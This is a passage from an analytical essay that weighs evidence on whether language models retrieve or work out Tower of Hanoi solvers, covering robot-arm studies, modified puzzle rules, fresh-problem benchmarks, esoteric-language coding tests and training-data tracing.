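The best experimental support Marcus has offered is a Tufts University study, *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026), in which a simulated robot arm played Hanoi with blocks on three platforms. The study compared a hybrid system with two versions of π0, a neural model that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The hybrid learned the rules from 50 demonstrations of stacking, worked out a plan with a conventional planning program, and used neural networks to see and move the blocks.

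With three blocks, the hybrid succeeded 95 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the better version of π0. Neither system had seen a full game with four blocks. The hybrid succeeded at it 78 percent of the time, and π0 never finished. Training π0 also used roughly 80 times as much energy as training the hybrid.

Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, called this a conceptual replication of the Apple result, in which models were "working fine" on small versions and broke down on larger ones. But a 34 percent success rate on the smallest version is not fine, and Duggan and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to poor physical execution, such as missed grasps, rather than a wrong order of moves. Their figures support this. The better π0 model completed a single move 87 percent of the time. Three blocks take seven moves, so if errors are independent,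 the expected success rate is 0.87 to the seventh power, or about 38 percent, close to what they observed. The same calculation gives 93 percent for the hybrid, which completed 99 percent of single moves, so poor execution explains nearly the whole gap between the hybrid and π0.

The four-block result is closer to what Marcus had in mind. For fifteen moves, the same calculation predicts a success rate of about 12 percent for π0, but the observed rate was zero. Both versions of π0 seemed to replay the three-block routine, moving the first block to the right-hand platform when the four-block solution starts by moving it to the middle one. One version did this even while a planner was giving it the correct instructions step by step. This looks very much like retrieval, but a small robot model retrieving arm movements after training on 300 episodes is very different from a language model writing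 a program.

Duggan and colleagues also gave GPT-5 pictures of the starting and goal positions and asked it for a plan in words. It produced an optimal plan in 84 percent of 50 trials and an invalid one in the rest. Two much smaller models never produced a valid plan. So GPT-5, a general-purpose language model, was fairly good at ordering the moves on these small towers without writing any code.

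## Can retrieved code be told apart from code a model has worked out?

Marcus and Apple's researchers both assumed that Tower of Hanoi solvers are common in training data, and such solvers are common on the web. Loyola Marymount University's *Tower of Hanoi*, a lab exercise for beginning programmers, contains three versions of a complete Python solver, an explanation of the method and the seven moves for three disks. Cafiero's Vermont course page has a solver in Prolog, a logic programming language, and points to another from a standard Prolog textbook.

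Lawsen's choice of Lua doesn't rule out retrieval. Code Golf's *Tower of Hanoi in Lua in Chars* ranks submitted Lua solvers by length, and the shortest has 57 characters. The ranking lists only lengths, and a 57-character program would look little like a readable function. But a six-line Python function needs only small changes of notation to become Lua, so a model trained on many Python solvers and a fair amount of Lua hardly needs a Lua solver to copy.

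None of this proves that a particular model trained on a particular page. Outsiders can't inspect the training data of the leading closed models, so Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, estimated how familiar a programming language is from public signs, such as the number of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. By such signs, a Hanoi solver in Python is among the most familiar code. Marcus's premise that models trained on such code is very probably true, but it doesn't show whether a model copied or derived a given function. A model could produce the same six lines either way, so a tester has to change the puzzle.

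### A rule that breaks the standard function

If the three pegs stand in a row and a disk may move only to a neighboring peg, a disk going from peg 0 to peg 2 has to stop at peg 1. The standard function breaks this rule within two moves. With an odd number of disks, its first move takes disk 1 straight from peg 0 to peg 2, and with an even number, its second move takes disk 2 along the same route.

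The new rule needs a new recursion. The largest disk makes two moves, and each time the smaller disks must all be on the end peg that it isn't using:

1. Move the N − 1 smaller disks from peg 0 to peg 2.
2. Move the largest disk from peg 0 to peg 1.
3. Move the smaller disks back from peg 2 to peg 0.
4. Move the largest disk from peg 1 to peg 2.
5. Move the smaller disks from peg 0 to peg 2.

In Python, with the same format for moves as before:

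```python
def hanoi_neighbors(n, source, target):
    if n == 0:
        return []
    return (hanoi_neighbors(n - 1, source, target)
            + [[n, source, 1]]
            + hanoi_neighbors(n - 1, target, source)
            + [[n, 1, target]]
            + hanoi_neighbors(n - 1, source, target))
```

The call for three disks is `hanoi_neighbors(3, 0, 2)`. If L(N) is the number of moves, then L(N) = 3L(N − 1) + 2, because the smaller disks cross three times and the largest disk moves twice. Starting from L(0) = 0, this gives L(N) = 3^N − 1, so three disks take 26 moves instead of 7, and eight take 6,560 instead of 255. No solution is shorter, because the rules force all five steps. N disks have exactly 3^N legal arrangements, so the solution passes through each one once.

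If a model answered this variant with the standard function, that would be a clear sign of retrieval. A new but wrong recursion would suggest that it had tried to work the problem out. A correct one would show that it had at least adapted what it had learned, unless this variant was also in its training data. It may well have been, because *The Tower of Hanoi and Finite Automata* (Allouche and Shallit, 2009) discusses it as the "lazy Tower of Hanoi", along with other versions that forbid some moves between pegs.

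A strict test therefore needs rules that nobody has published. An examiner could decide, for instance, that even-numbered disks may move only between neighboring pegs while odd-numbered disks move freely. The standard function still works for three disks, because disk 2 moves only between neighboring pegs, but with four disks it breaks the rule on its second move. A model that tested the function only on three disks would miss the mistake. With four disks, disk 4 has to stop at the middle peg, so the three smaller disks must cross from end to end three times, taking 7 moves each time. Adding disk 4's own two moves, the shortest solution takes 23 moves, compared with 15 for the ordinary puzzle. The examiner doesn't need a published solution, since a computer can search every position (ten disks have only 59,049). Someone may have thought of this rule before, but that becomes less likely as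 the rules get odder.

None of the Hanoi studies described so far ran the most direct experiment, which would be to ask a model to write the function under changed rules. The evidence therefore has to come from tests that change something else.

### The same puzzle in disguise

Chan saw models do better on River Crossing when it used its traditional names, though only the wording had changed. This suggests retrieval, because a model that can work out the puzzle should do equally well with either wording, whereas retrieving a memorized solution may depend on the familiar words.

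But Chan also argued that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was probably trying to solve the River Crossing puzzle, not reciting a solution, because it failed even though solutions are easy to find. Apple's researchers had suggested that larger versions of the puzzle are rare on the web, but he easily found solutions for three pairs, including on Wikipedia. This is compatible with his other observation, because a model may recall a solution under one wording and try to derive it under another. However, Chan gave no counts, and he examined lists of moves, not code.

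In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) disguised Tower of Hanoi by numbering its ten disks at random instead of by size, so a memorized list of moves would name the wrong disks. They also told the models how to choose the disk for each move from the position of the last 1 in the move's binary number. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, and its last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. The researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 for the first c moves, usually 200 times for each value of c.

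Accuracy still collapsed as c grew. Raju and Netrapalli blame small errors in attention, the mechanism by which a model picks out the relevant earlier tokens. In their account, these errors build up over a long text until they are large enough to produce a wrong token. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and a number q of plausible directions for an error. When q is 2, it reduces to

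accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

If such a model solves seven disks (127 moves) 70 percent of the time, the formula predicts that it will solve eight disks (255 moves) 26 percent of the time. With q at 4, the full formula predicts 12 percent. A constant error rate per move would give 49 percent. These values of q are only illustrations, but they show that accumulating noise can make accuracy fall much more steeply than a constant error rate would, even in a model that follows the right method.

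Utsho and colleagues treated an abrupt collapse as a sign of pattern matching and expected true algorithmic reasoning to decline gradually. If Raju and Netrapalli are right, the shape of the decline can't distinguish the two. Their formula fit most of the eight tasks they tried, though a good fit doesn't prove the cause. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, and they suspect the model switched methods for numbers of different lengths. When they made the model follow one method, the formula fit.

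Shuffling the labels also does little to rule out recall, since a model could recall the usual list and substitute the new numbers. Because the prompt supplied the rule, the experiment tests how well a model carries out a method, not where it got the method.

### Fresh puzzles and newer models

*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) generates new problems for every test. It tested 101 models on 44 kinds of task, including Hanoi puzzles with 3 to 12 disks, randomly named pegs and random starting positions. A memorized list of moves won't work from a random start, and neither will the six-line function, which assumes that all the disks begin on one peg.

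Most of the open-source models did well with three to five disks and failed completely with six or more. Reasoning models got further than ordinary ones, failing at move 89 rather than move 23 in an analysis of a 127-move solution. Srivastava and colleagues claim only to have ruled out memorized problems. They count a general strategy learned from similar problems as genuine learning, which would include recursion learned from a textbook. That definition is reasonable, but it doesn't address the memorized-code reply.

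In 2026, Utsho and colleagues tested six models on Hanoi without code. All six reliably solved the two easiest levels, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 avoided a complete collapse at the fourth. GPT-5 Pro failed at that level despite having the best score across the study's nine puzzles. Utsho and colleagues suggest that models get relatively far on Hanoi because they can imitate a repetitive, recursive template more reliably than they can search for a solution. If so, a correct move list would partly reflect familiarity with the template, but they didn't test this explanation separately.

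The standard puzzle is no longer much of a test when models can use code. Raju and Netrapalli note that LLMs can easily write programs for all the tasks they studied, including Hanoi. Across BeyondBench as a whole, removing tools lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 16.81 percent and that of GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, by 43.95 percent. So the gap between writing a method and carrying it out without tools persisted after Apple's paper, but a larger gap doesn't show whether the model retrieved the method.

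### New programming problems

For evidence about code, Marcus cited LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of programming contest problems whose makers keep adding new ones so that models are less likely to have trained on the answers. In the original 2025 results, the best model without tools solved 53 percent of the medium problems on its first attempt and none of the hard ones. Marcus wrote that performance on hard problems "drops to zero when you control nicely for contamination". He compared this to an earlier result he had discussed with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, in which models did badly on contest problems when tested within six hours of the contest.

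The zero on hard problems does not establish Marcus's conclusion. Hard problems differ from easier ones in more than novelty, since the benchmark's difficulty levels reflect how well human contestants did. Measuring the effect of contamination would require comparing old and new problems of equal difficulty. The 53 percent on medium problems is also hard to reconcile with his view, since a model is unlikely to solve half of a set of recent problems by recalling exact solutions. But contest problems reuse standard techniques, so success may still depend heavily on having seen those techniques before.

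Scores on such tests have risen a great deal. Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026) ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first on the original LiveCodeBench, a separate benchmark from the Pro version, with 90.52 percent as of September 1, 2026. Vals AI, which runs benchmarks on commercial models, no longer tests new releases on the original because scores have leveled off near the top. The high score is strong evidence of skill at this kind of problem but weaker evidence against retrieval. Later models can train on problems once they are public, so such a benchmark protects against contamination only while its problems are newer than the models.

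### Familiar problems in unfamiliar languages

Sharma and Chopra gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same problems in different programming languages. They wrote 80 problems, ranging from adding two numbers to measuring how far a list is out of order. The best models solved all 80 in Python and JavaScript. The researchers then asked for the same programs in five esoteric languages, which are deliberately strange. Brainfuck has only eight commands, Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks, and a Shakespeare program reads like a play. The prompt included the language's documentation, and a program had to pass six tests to count as correct.

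| Language | Projects on GitHub | Problems solved, best result |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 80 of 80 |
| JavaScript | 648,084 | 80 of 80 |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 5 of 80 |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0 of 80 |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 9 of 80 |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1 of 80 |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2 of 80 |

GPT-5.4 achieved the best result in the esoteric languages, solving 9 problems in Befunge-98 after it had seen error messages and revised its programs up to five times. Three worked examples in the prompt raised average accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points. Sharma and Chopra cite another experiment in which examples raised accuracy much more, from 16.7 to 30.8 percent, in Pyth, a close relative of Python.

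This is good evidence that these models' programming skill depends on familiar languages. But the esoteric languages are very hard to write as well as rare, and the table suggests that rarity isn't the only cause of difficulty. Models did better in Befunge-98 than in Brainfuck, even though Befunge-98 has less than a twentieth as many projects. Sharma and Chopra call the deliberately exotic syntax the more important cause.

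Failure in Brainfuck also does not show that the Python programs were copies. A person who can explain a proof in English but not in Finnish may still understand it. A fairer test of retrieval would use an invented language with ordinary loops and functions but new keywords, so that a model would have no program to copy and the language itself would not be hard to use.

### Tracing a function back to its source

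A more direct approach is to look for the training documents behind an answer. Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this for two models made by Cohere, using 5 million of their training documents. They used influence functions, which estimate how much a model's answer would change if a document had counted for more or less in training.

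For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and they differed from question to question. For simple mathematics problems, the influential documents rarely contained the answer. The same documents tended to matter for different problems of the same type, and many showed a method, for example in a formula or code. Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models had learned general procedures from such documents.

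That supports Chan's view that learning from examples can produce more general rules. It helps less with Hanoi, where the procedure is itself the requested answer. A course page with a complete solver teaches the method and also contains the finished function, so a high influence score for that page would be consistent with either retrieval or understanding.

OLMoTrace (2025), a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, instead searches the training data of the institute's open models for passages that match an output word for word. A long exact match that includes an odd comment or variable name would be strong evidence of copying. A match of six ordinary lines would be much weaker evidence, since two programmers can write the same short function independently. The lack of a match wouldn't rule out a copy with renamed variables. Outsiders can't run either kind of analysis on the closed models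 that Lawsen tested.

### Results with no published solution

In 2026, AI systems solved problems whose answers nobody could have retrieved. An internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*, May 2026). *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, November 2026) describes an AI-generated proof of how quickly the work of multiplying two large matrices must grow with their size. Many researchers had expected a different answer, so the model could not have just repeated the prevailing view. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) reports that models given research tasks from Epoch AI's own work reused existing ideas and relied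 on their first attempts. The proofs refute any general claim that language models can only retrieve, while Epoch AI's finding suggests that they still often reuse familiar ideas, at least when a task has no precise statement to prove. Neither shows how a 2025 model produced a Hanoi solver. The models behind the proofs are newer and much stronger than the ones Lawsen tested, and even a model that can find new mathematics may simply recall a textbook function when asked for it.
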